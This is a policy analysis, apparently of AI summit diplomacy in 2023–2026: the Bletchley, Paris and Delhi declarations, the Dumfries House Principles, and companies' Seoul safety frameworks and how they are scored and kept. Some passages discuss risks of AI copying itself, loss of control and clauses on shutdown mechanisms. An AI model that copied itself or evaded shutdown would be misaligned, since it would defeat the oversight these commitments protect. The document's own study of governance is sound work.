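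Closing a market to untested models works only if the coalition is prepared to do without them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the *Journal* that exclusion from the most advanced AI could make a country economically uncompetitive almost immediately, and a coalition that bars a model imposes some of that exclusion on itself. Its threat to bar a model is more believable if it has a good alternative. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian company Cohere, told the G7 leaders that democracies should aim to produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable. Until democracies have that second model, a middle-power meeting can plausibly agree on common tests or on what members will require of companies that sell to them, but it probably cannot guarantee early access to an American model.

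### China, neutral hosts and private talks

The Bletchley organisers invited China. Its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, appeared on the same stage as the US commerce secretary, and China signed the declaration. Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray, writing for the Atlantic Council the following week, reported that Wu also attended the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, which nobody acknowledged publicly at the time. They considered his presence necessary because of China's position in AI development and the wide use of its technology outside Western democracies.

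Keeping a guest's attendance quiet can make an invitation easier for both sides, because neither has to defend it at home, but it also means outsiders cannot tell who was consulted. Buckingham Palace confirmed that China was represented at Dumfries House but gave no details, according to NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026). Reporter.gr, citing palace statements, identified one guest as the chair of China's expert committee on AI governance. Such an expert can explain Chinese thinking and carry messages home, but probably cannot commit the government. Direct talks between officials are better suited to securing commitments.

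The purpose of a meeting can rule China out. Macron said at the G7 that democracies ultimately want to keep authoritarian governments from getting advanced AI. A meeting about sharing access among democracies can hardly include China. But China's absence would make a meeting about reporting accidents much weaker. A host who wants to discuss both topics should consider separate meetings.

Rivals may also accept an invitation more readily from someone who is not negotiating with them. The King sent the invitations to the Dumfries House meeting, and the Ditchley Foundation organised the discussion. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that about 30 people were expected, and that a royal official said the King would listen and encourage debate without offering his own views. Gina Neff of Responsible AI UK, a research group with government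 funding, thought the King might be well placed to bring about agreement. In *Amid growing AI fears, King Charles meets with industry leaders in Scotland*, Al-Kassab (2026) reports her view that the heads of AI companies differ a good deal over safety.

The King was less neutral than the official had promised. In his opening speech he spoke of "existential dangers" and asked whether the world needed sufficient means of control before it was too late. Britain also had an interest. It hoped to act as a broker between the United States and China before taking over the G20 presidency, and Reporter.gr describes the royal invitation as part of that effort. The King's advantage was that he does not regulate or compete with any of the companies, so their heads could attend without seeming to give way to anyone. Because he has no authority over them, he also cannot make them do anything afterwards.

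Hosts can also encourage frank talk by limiting what guests may repeat. Under the Chatham House Rule, which applied to most of the Ottawa meeting, people may report what they heard but may not attribute it to a person or organisation. The Ditchley Foundation has its own version, set out in the programme for its *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025). Guests speak for themselves and not for their employers, and the rule also covers conversations outside the formal sessions.

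The Ottawa remarks show both the value and the drawback of such rules. Without them, an adviser might not have said that a call from the prime minister would achieve nothing. But readers cannot check the claim about worried staff in California, because they don't know who made it or whom that person met. Anonymity would also make a promise worthless, since nobody could later hold the speaker to it. Hosts therefore need to publish any commitments with names attached, even if they keep the discussion private.

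### The people who were not invited

Critics of invitation-only meetings say that they favour companies and shut out the people whom AI affects. The Bletchley summit gave them some evidence. Hall and Ray praised the presence of governments such as those of Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, but found few other participants from poorer regions. European and American research institutions, often with funding from large technology companies, took up many of the places, and the companies themselves were well represented. Guests from outside government learned a month or less before the summit that they could attend. British visas took three weeks on average, so some guests would have had about a week left to find money and book travel.

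Hall and Ray thought the companies' influence also affected the agenda. Distant catastrophic risks may be easier for governments and companies to agree on than disinformation or copyright, which some participants are already disputing. Activists excluded from the Dumfries House summit wrote anti-AI slogans on nearby beaches. Al-Kassab reports that some of them had recently protested against new data centres.

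Leaving countries out also raises a question of principle. Kahler describes how the United States promoted open organisations after 1945, partly in the belief that exclusive deals gave powerful countries more leverage over weak ones. Poorer countries could hope to meet the International Monetary Fund's requirements for joining, but an invitation-only summit has no requirements they can meet to get in. Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), a post on an international law blog, criticised Naím and those who replied to him for almost ignoring norms and legality. Exclusion can also become a practical problem when hosts want other countries to adopt the result. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) warned that the Council of Europe's AI treaty might repel states that saw it as the work of a "closed shop".

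The organisers reply that their guest lists were broader than the photographs suggest and their aims more modest. According to PTI's *Britain’s King Charles celebrates new set of ‘Humane Principles for AI’*, the King's participants included people from universities, civil society and philanthropy. The Ditchley Foundation said the resulting principles did not prescribe a system of regulation, and the King hoped they would help sustain a wider conversation. In its chair's statement after Bletchley, the UK government similarly said that a single summit could not resolve the challenges of frontier AI and called for engaging "globally, and inclusively". In Paris, four organisations from outside government and business signed the text, and others can still do so.

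A meeting about AI safety needs the AI companies, and Hall and Ray thought that no set of rules was likely to work without their support. But those who are only invited to sign a finished text cannot change it. Patrick gives the example of the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States started in 2003 with a few like-minded countries to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Other countries could join if they accepted the founders' norms and priorities. Patrick saw this as an advantage for the founders, because their aims were more likely to survive as the group grew.

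How much it matters who is left out depends on what the summit is meant to produce. Leaving out a community near a data centre does limited harm if the summit is drawing up a contact list for AI emergencies, since the community may have little to add. It has a much stronger claim to be heard on principles meant to express the interests of humanity. A host can meet some of the criticism without enlarging the meeting by inviting people earlier, paying for travel and publishing the guest list. Publishing a draft for comment would do more, but governments find it harder to give way in private once they have defended a position in public.

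## Agreeing a statement of principles

Some hosts want a meeting to produce only a statement of principles. King Charles III began work on one on 17 September 2026, when he welcomed about 30 people to Dumfries House for a discussion organised by the Ditchley Foundation. Most reports give only that date, but one describes a two-day meeting. On 4 December, Ditchley published ten principles for AI, and the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch them.

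### The Dumfries House Principles

Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III diez* (2026) goes through all ten. In paraphrase, they are:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve human beings and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and must not go unchecked.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are ultimate.
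6. The principles apply in the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI can and should create more opportunities for fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should extend the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

Some passages of the text are more specific than these headlines. The National quotes the sentence "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." Another, which Infobae takes from the *Guardian*, concerns absolute limits on biological weapons, AI systems that copy themselves without human help, and attacks on critical systems. Such limits will require an international agreement, and anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should have to answer for it. An Associated Press report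 carried by Gulf News adds that developers must address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks".

The list looks like the result of bargaining. The companies got a first principle that praises their product, and the King got a mention of the environment, a cause he has promoted for decades. But this is a guess, because the talks that produced the text were confidential.

Reports differ on who wrote the statement. Constantin's *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes principles drawn up with Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and others, while Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) says Ditchley wrote them. Both would be right if Ditchley's staff drafted the principles and the companies sent comments.

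It is also unclear what the companies agreed to. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reports that leading technology firms "agreed" the principles, and Thesis9 reports that companies put their names to them. But the launch reports mostly describe people attending and praising the text. Anthropic sent its regional policy leader, Liam Booth-Smith, after sending its head of global affairs in September. The best-known supporter, Demis Hassabis, still chairs Google DeepMind, but The National reports that he stopped running Google's AI work in August. Probably neither man decides when a model is ready for release. Anyone who wants to hold a company to the principles should therefore first ask it to confirm that the company itself, and not only its guest, supports them.

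Ditchley acknowledges that the principles have limits. According to IT-Online, they do not address regulation and cannot settle questions such as what form AI will finally take or how people will see themselves once they are no longer the only source of advanced intelligence. Ditchley offers them as values and limits for judging later choices, and the King told his guests that the principles could never be "the final word". Newspapers nicknamed them "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, but Thesis9 notes that they are voluntary and carry no penalties. The original 1215 charter, by contrast, let 25 barons seize the king's castles if he broke it.

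### Four questions for any such text

A reader can judge how much a text commits anyone to by asking four questions about each clause. Does it rule out anything a signatory now does? Does it name someone who has to act? Does it set a date? Could an outsider show that someone had broken it? The table applies these questions to the headlines of three Dumfries House principles.

| Principle | Rules out current conduct? | Names an actor? | Sets a date? | Could an outsider show a breach? |
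|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prudence at the frontier is common sense | No | No | No | No |
| AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design | Only on a strict reading | No | No | Not without an agreed measure |
| Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are ultimate | Not that anyone has shown | Only "humans" | No | Perhaps, in a clear case |

Prudence is too vague to be a useful principle, because a company that tests a new model for a week before releasing it and a company that waits six months can both truthfully call themselves prudent.

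The principle on honesty is harder to judge. Chatbots still sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, so on a strict reading every developer at the reception was already in breach. On a loose reading, a company complies if it tries to make its models honest, which all the companies say they do. The principle sets no measure, such as a maximum error rate on a particular test, so each company can choose the reading that suits it.

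The accountability principle is a little easier to check. If an AI system shut down part of a power grid, an outsider could ask the operator which person answers for that decision. If the operator could not name anyone, most people would say it had broken the principle. The operator could still reply that the stakes were serious but not "ultimate".

The more specific passages partly improve on the headlines. The sentence on foreseeable harms names developers and deployers but does not divide responsibility between them, which is what they disagree about. Data Protection Report's *UK government's response to AI White Paper consultation* (2024) explains why. The law commonly places liability on the last actor in the chain, usually whoever uses the technology, so the companies that build a model and could best reduce its risks may have little legal reason to do so. Developers should bear more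 responsibility than they do now if "proportionate" means in proportion to control over the risk, but not if it means in proportion to closeness to the harm.

The passage on absolute limits names three concrete dangers, which is unusual for a statement of principles. But it leaves the limits to be set by a future international agreement, and specifies neither a date nor a negotiator for that agreement.

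A clause that passed all four questions might read: "From 1 March 2027, each company that supports these principles will have an outside body test every new frontier model for the ability to copy itself, and will publish the result before release." This would rule out releasing an untested model, and anyone could check the company's website for the result. But it would be a voluntary commitment rather than a principle, so a text that claims only to state values is not badly drafted because it fails the four questions. They are more useful when a host presents a text as a breakthrough and a reader wants to know whether it contains more than principles.

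### How negotiators reach wording that everyone accepts

A week before a summit, the sherpas' draft might still have disputed words in brackets: "Developers [will] [should] report serious incidents to governments [where appropriate]." The brackets show the chair what each side wants and so what it might trade. If one side gets "will" and the other gets "where appropriate", the sentence sounds firm, but the developer still decides when a report is appropriate.

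The Bletchley Declaration has several phrases that countries with different policies could accept. It says the signatories' approach to regulation "could include" classifying AI by risk, "where appropriate" and "based on national circumstances". The European Union, which was then finishing a law built on risk categories, could read this as support for it. The United States had no such law and could sign without promising to write one.

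Some words are already broad enough to need no qualifier. On the day the Dumfries House text came out, for example, several people each emphasised something different in it. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, told LBC that under the principles AI always has to be constrained so that it cannot escape. George Osborne of OpenAI said that those building the technology had a responsibility to let safety set the pace of progress. Hassabis, quoted in Khaleej Times, valued the initiative because "it looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, wanted engineers to make clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. If a government tried to turn the principles into law, it would soon find out how far these four agree.

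Negotiators can also leave a problem for others to solve. The passage on absolute limits, for example, leaves them to an international agreement. The companies may have had a good reason for this, since a developer that accepted such a limit alone might lose business to rivals. But a company that supports such a passage gives up nothing until governments act.

If participants will never agree to a sentence, the host can take it out of the joint text and publish it in a statement of its own. At Bletchley, the UK Government issued a chair's statement alongside the declaration, reporting that participants saw "a narrow window for clear, decisive, and committed action" before much more powerful models arrived. Because no other country has to sign a chair's statement, it can be more pointed than a joint text, but it shows only what the host thought participants had said.

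No national delegations had to approve every word of the Dumfries House principles. According to Infobae, the King said he had heard of a robust debate and some disagreements, but also of a remarkable willingness to listen. Outsiders cannot tell what the disagreements were about or which phrases settled them. The principles are therefore harder to interpret than a government text, whose earlier drafts often leak.

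### Following one phrase from Bletchley

Even a text that fails all four questions can later give people who disagree a shared vocabulary, drafters of new documents something to cite, and critics a standard to quote. Enough time has passed since the Bletchley Declaration to check whether this happens.

The declaration applies the term "frontier AI" to highly capable general-purpose models that could perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The term also covers some specialised AI that could do similar harm. Three months later, in February 2024, the British government's plans for regulating AI used a nearly identical definition for "highly capable general-purpose AI", as Data Protection Report shows. In May 2024, the companies that made safety commitments in Seoul defined frontier AI the same way, except that they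 wrote "the most advanced models" without "today's".

The British government had already used almost the same words in a discussion paper published in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit. At the summit, 28 countries endorsed what had been one government's working definition, and companies from several countries could then adopt it without seeming to take orders from London. The British document might have contained the phrase even without the declaration, so the Seoul commitments are better evidence that the declaration helped. But Britain co-hosted that summit too and may have supplied the wording again.

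A shared definition is a modest result, but it lets companies and governments discuss a promise without first arguing about which models it covers. A phrase can also be widely adopted without changing what anyone has to do. In its 2024 document, for example, the British government said that binding measures for such models would probably be necessary one day, but that it would not "rush to regulate".

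Older statements of principles have had similar results. In 2017, a conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles for AI, one of which is that research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". A later resolution in the California legislature, which LegiScan reproduces, lists all of them. The resolution gave the principles official recognition, but a resolution of this kind expresses an opinion and doesn't require companies to do anything.

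The European Commission's ethics guidelines got further. Their seven headings include human oversight, transparency and accountability, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission notes that the EU's AI Act refers to them. The European Commission also proposed the Act, so it could put its own principles into the draft. Neither Ditchley nor the King has that power, so their principles need a government or a company to adopt them.

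Critics can use a statement immediately. Thesis9 points out that people could quote the Dumfries House Principles back at the companies. If OpenAI released a model in a hurry, for example, a journalist could ask how this fitted with prudence at the frontier and with Osborne's remark about the pace of progress. The question would embarrass OpenAI only if it had clearly endorsed the text, which is another reason for a host to publish a list of supporters.

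### Three declarations and their signatures

The official summits show how a text changes when a host wants more signatures. The table compares how the three declarations treat the dangers of the most capable models.

| Declaration | Signatories | United States | On the dangers of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | signed | "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
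| Paris, February 2025 | 62 countries, the EU and the African Union | refused | praise for the earlier safety summits; more work on information integrity and transparency |
| Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries | signed | better understanding of security aspects remains important; voluntary measures led by industry |

Between the Bletchley summit and the Delhi summit just over two years later, the number of signatures roughly tripled, while the language on safety grew milder. According to the UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the Bletchley signatories were particularly concerned about risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and accepted that people might lose control of a model by accident. At Delhi, governments including the United States and China were able to sign a text that made AI security sound like a subject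 for further study.

The gap between Bletchley's 28 signatures and Delhi's 86 reflects the guest lists at least as much as the texts. Britain invited only a few dozen governments to Bletchley, so its declaration could not have collected 86 signatures whatever it contained. More than 100 countries sent delegations to Delhi. The totals alone therefore don't show that hosts gain signatures by weakening the safety language.

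The Paris statement does not fit the simple account either. It was milder than Bletchley's on catastrophic risk, but the United States and Britain, two of the most important potential signatories, still did not sign it. Their reasons were nearly opposite. American officials worried that regulation would hold back innovation, while the British government found the text too weak. Strengthening it to satisfy Britain would probably have made the United States even less likely to sign. A new American administration had also taken office three weeks before the summit.

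When Britain refused to sign, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact said in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe AI, and that ministers could not go on leaving critical decisions about misinformation to technology companies. Yet the text that Britain rejected committed its signatories to little more than an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach. Governments evidently draw criticism for refusing to sign even a vague statement, which helps to explain why so many sign.

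The United States rejoined the signatories at Delhi while still opposing international rules. The head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. It could still sign the declaration because nothing in it amounted to global governance.

Since larger groups tend to settle on weaker clauses, a host should decide before the negotiation which sentence it will not give up. For Bletchley, the sentence on catastrophic harm would have been a good choice, because it put China and the United States on record for the first time as agreeing that the danger was real. If a delegation will not accept the sentence, the host can publish it with fewer signatures. A host that has not decided beforehand will probably give way on the last evening, when losing a signature seems worse than dropping the sentence.

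### Whether weak promises help

Critics disagreed about whether the Delhi declaration was worth having. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, saw it as another set of generic voluntary promises. She thought its broad support, and the American signature in particular, showed how generic it was. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned about advanced AI for years, thought the most important thing was that there were any commitments at all.

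Russell and Kak can both accept that the text is weak, but they disagree about whether a weak text makes a stronger one more likely. Russell is right to welcome it if governments treat it as a first step, but if they use it to show voters they have dealt with the problem, it may delay the laws Kak would prefer.

The record partly supports each of them. Within about six months of the Bletchley Declaration, companies had made specific promises in Seoul and scientists had delivered the interim version of the report that the summit had commissioned. But 27 months after Bletchley, governments signed a text in Delhi that was weaker on safety than the original declaration. Bletchley's early success probably had more to do with the arrangements around the declaration than with its wording. South Korea had agreed to co-host another summit within six months, so officials had a date to work towards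 and a host who would have been embarrassed to have nothing to announce.

Russell, who now heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles. But according to Infobae, he told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not go on deciding alone what happens. He said the companies themselves warn that their products could threaten human existence, while governments offer them tax breaks and data centres. He thought it was time for governments to listen. For Russell, then, a voluntary statement is useful partly as an admission by developers. Once they have helped write a text that mentions existential risk, a minister proposing a law can point out that the industry raised the problem itself.

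That argument works only if a minister proposes something. The King seems to want this too. At the reception he asked for "more rapid and practical implementation" of the principles and said there was little time to lose. The National reports that the British government wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory coalition of the willing, and that Prime Minister Andy Burnham is due to outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December.

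The passage on absolute limits calls for an international agreement on biological weapons, self-copying AI and attacks on critical systems. Burnham can use it as a starting point because people from the leading companies helped to produce the text. If the agreement he wants from the Manchester summit in November 2027 sets limits on those three dangers, it would be reasonable to give the Dumfries House meeting some of the credit. It should not get all of it, since Burnham was already calling for an agreement before the King published anything.

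## Getting specific promises from companies and checking them

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit. The companies were named, and the document and deadline were specific, so outsiders could later count how many had kept the promise.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, lists 16 signatories. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI are American. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The British government's page, *Frontier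 AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia had been added by 7 February 2025.

Each company promised to publish a framework on severe risks before the summit in France. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring the risk below the threshold.

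The text also gives companies some discretion. They consult their home governments "as appropriate", and they may withhold commercially sensitive information if publishing it would do more harm than good. They may also change their approach as the science develops, if they explain the change publicly.

Some parts of this promise are much easier to check than others. On 11 February 2025, anyone could check online whether a company had published a framework. Finding out whether the framework contains real thresholds requires reading it closely, and finding out whether the company follows it usually requires access to the company's test results and internal decisions, which few outsiders have.

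### Who published a framework

METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, lists the published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Soon after the deadline, the list had eleven, though xAI's was only a draft. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, so at most 62.5 per cent of those sixteen met the deadline, about the same as the share of promises that G7 governments keep in full.

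Nvidia published its framework soon afterwards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, and the count was still twelve in December. METR named six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

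The deadline seems to have worked on most of the companies that took it seriously. In the ten months after Seoul, the number of companies with a framework rose from three to twelve, then stayed there for the next nine. Other pressures, such as the European Union's new AI law, may have contributed, but they would not explain why the number stopped growing just after the deadline.

Companies that missed the deadline faced few consequences. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, found that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Four months later, Mistral signed the Paris Call. A host who wants to avoid this could ask each company about its earlier promises before inviting it to make new ones.

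### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish a framework that omits what it promised to include. METR's December 2025 comparison found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Naver, Amazon and xAI had halting conditions only for deployment, while Magic and Nvidia had them only for development. Six companies had thresholds and both halting conditions: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. On this count, six of the 20 signatories had a framework with the main elements they had promised.

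Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, examined the same twelve documents in more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each one. For example, a framework got 25 per cent on a criterion the company had only begun to address, and 75 per cent on one it covered well. Commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will".

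The median framework scored 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. Almost every company scored zero on identifying kinds of risk it had not already listed, and none reached 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices, so these numbers look worse than they are. It is more useful to compare each company with what other AI companies already do. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' answers on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This helps a host negotiate, because a company will find it hard to call a measure impractical when a competitor has already adopted it. For example, only Anthropic described in detail a post similar to a chief risk officer,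 and the median score on that criterion was zero.

SaferAI is not entirely independent, because it helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 per cent, and its director later signed the Paris Call. Stelling and colleagues disclose the work for G42 and publish the reasons for each score, so readers can check the scores. A bigger limitation is that they scored only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document could score below a careless one with a long document.

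### What companies could show they had done

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to score how well sixteen companies had kept eight commitments on testing, security and public trust, which they had accepted from the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They gave a point only if they found evidence in what the company had made public by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and agreed on 76 per cent before discussing the rest.

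The average score was 53 per cent, ranging from 13 for Apple to 83 for OpenAI. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight in the second group averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fit the commitments. If so, their scores overstate how much the promise changed.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need in order to copy a trained model. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but the company results support the lower figure. Three companies met two of the three criteria, and Amazon and Google, the only others above zero, must have met one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent.

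A company could score zero and still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require public evidence. Companies also have good reason to keep their defences secret from thieves. High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated images and sound, but many passed only because they made no models that produce either. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also helps to advertise the models.

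The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers a wider range of conduct and relies more on judgement. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The average grade was a D+ (about 1.3, where an A is 4). The companies were weakest on plans for preventing catastrophe from far more capable AI, where six of the nine failed.

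Company rankings sometimes differ between studies. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit promises, but Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the index. Anyone who cites a score should therefore say whether it measures what a company wrote or what it did.

### Broken promises and changed ones

The first dispute over a broken summit promise came before the Seoul summit opened. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute pre-release access. The agreement lacked detail, so a company could say it was still working out the terms.

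After the Seoul deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused most of the original signatories of falling short. Its press release, reposted by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. The group checked whether each company had met every part of the promise, so it faulted Meta, which had published a framework, as well as Mistral, which had not. Meta would count as having kept the promise by the standard of METR's list. A host can prevent some of this disagreement by stating in the text which parts a company must meet to count as compliant.

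xAI's case is more serious. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, a model whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. It could argue that a draft does not bind anyone. But if a company can remove a threshold after its model has passed it, the threshold gives the public no protection.

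Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute called this a "walk-back" and told Anthropic to reverse it. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained both halting conditions. The institute's index did not assess the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

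The argument for such a change is that a company that pauses alone may leave less careful rivals in the lead. The argument against it is that the companies could already foresee competition when they made the pledge, and that the public needs a pledge to pause most when pausing is expensive. Stelling and colleagues add that if every company measures its own risk against its competitors', standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

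It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise. The text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, but it also commits them not to develop a model whose risks they cannot bring below the threshold, with no exception for competition. The revision could be read as changing only the approach or as removing the commitment itself, and the Seoul text names nobody to decide which reading is right.

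A host should separate promises that a company can keep alone, such as publishing a framework, from those that depend on its rivals, such as a pause. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But according to the index, all of this support depended on several companies stopping together, in countries including the United States and China, on terms that others could verify. Nobody had defined what would trigger the pause or who would rule on disputes.

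### The Paris Call, clause by clause

The Paris Call covers more topics than the Seoul commitments, but its promises are less specific. The table follows the Dutch government's version of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). None of the clauses has a date.

| Subject | Who has to act | Key words | What limits the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Policymakers, researchers, developers | "committed to establishing" | Nobody in particular has to start the work |
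| Published findings and a shared repository | All signatories | "agree to publish" | Covers only non-sensitive findings |
| Safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Covers only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Responsibility for large-scale damage | Policymakers | "recognize the need" | No promise to pass a law |
| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | No format or minimum content |
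| Independent evaluation of models | Developers | commit to "support" it | "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" | Covers only operations "within their control" |
| Removal of a model's safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | No action |
| Internal governance | Developers | "committed to working on" it | No minimum standard |
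| Incident alerts | Policymakers, researchers, developers | "committed to" sharing information | A new mechanism is only an idea to explore |
| Whistleblower channels | Policymakers | "commit to offer" | Covers only systemic risks |

The clause on safety standards has the strongest verb, but it has little effect unless a government acts first. If a country hasn't set or recognised any standards, a company there has nothing to comply with.

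The shutdown clause is more useful because it covers training and internal use as well as models on sale, so it could matter if a model started to behave dangerously before release. But "within their control" excludes copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. A developer can already stop a model by switching off its own servers, so the clause may not require anything new. It would be easier to check if it read: "By 30 June 2027, each developer will show an outside evaluator that it can stop a training run within ten minutes, and will publish the evaluator's finding."

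The disclosure clause repeats a promise that five of the companies had already made. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI agreed in Seoul to report their models' capabilities and limitations. Repeating the promise may still be useful. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest total score, but did not find enough public evidence by the end of 2024 that it reported its flagship model's limitations. A reader could now check whether OpenAI reports them more fully for its newest model.

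The whistleblower clause should also be easy to check, because a government either offers a confidential channel or does not. Governments still have to decide who runs the channel and what protection its users get. For example, an employee who has signed an agreement not to criticise the company needs to know whether using the channel would breach it.

Unless promises have deadlines, nobody can tell whether a signatory is late in keeping them. Governments could use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to set deadlines, perhaps starting with the shared repository, since it needs an owner and a web address before anyone can publish in it.

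### Two versions of the Paris text

The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), last updated on the evening of the meeting, lists the same six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups as the news reports do. The Dutch version, published the next morning, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine countries. It leaves out one company, Japan's Sakana AI, and all the civil society groups.

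If the Dutch list is right, Britain and Japan signed the Paris Call after all. The Canadian page says the declaration "is being updated", so the three countries may have joined overnight. But then Sakana AI and the four civil society groups should still be on the later list. The nine countries are also exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color, so an official may have copied a list of participants by mistake.

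The wording differs too. In the Canadian version, the signatories see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds "verification", meaning that another party checks whether an agreement is being kept. The word appears in an introductory passage and creates no duty, but a government proposing inspections could later cite it, and a company opposing them could answer that the Canadian version doesn't mention verification.

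Neither government calls its version final, so it is unclear which one is. Anyone who needs to know whether Britain signed can ask the British government or the Élysée. A host can avoid this problem by publishing one numbered text on its website, with the date each party signed, and asking other governments to link to it instead of copying it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six weeks before the Paris meeting, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

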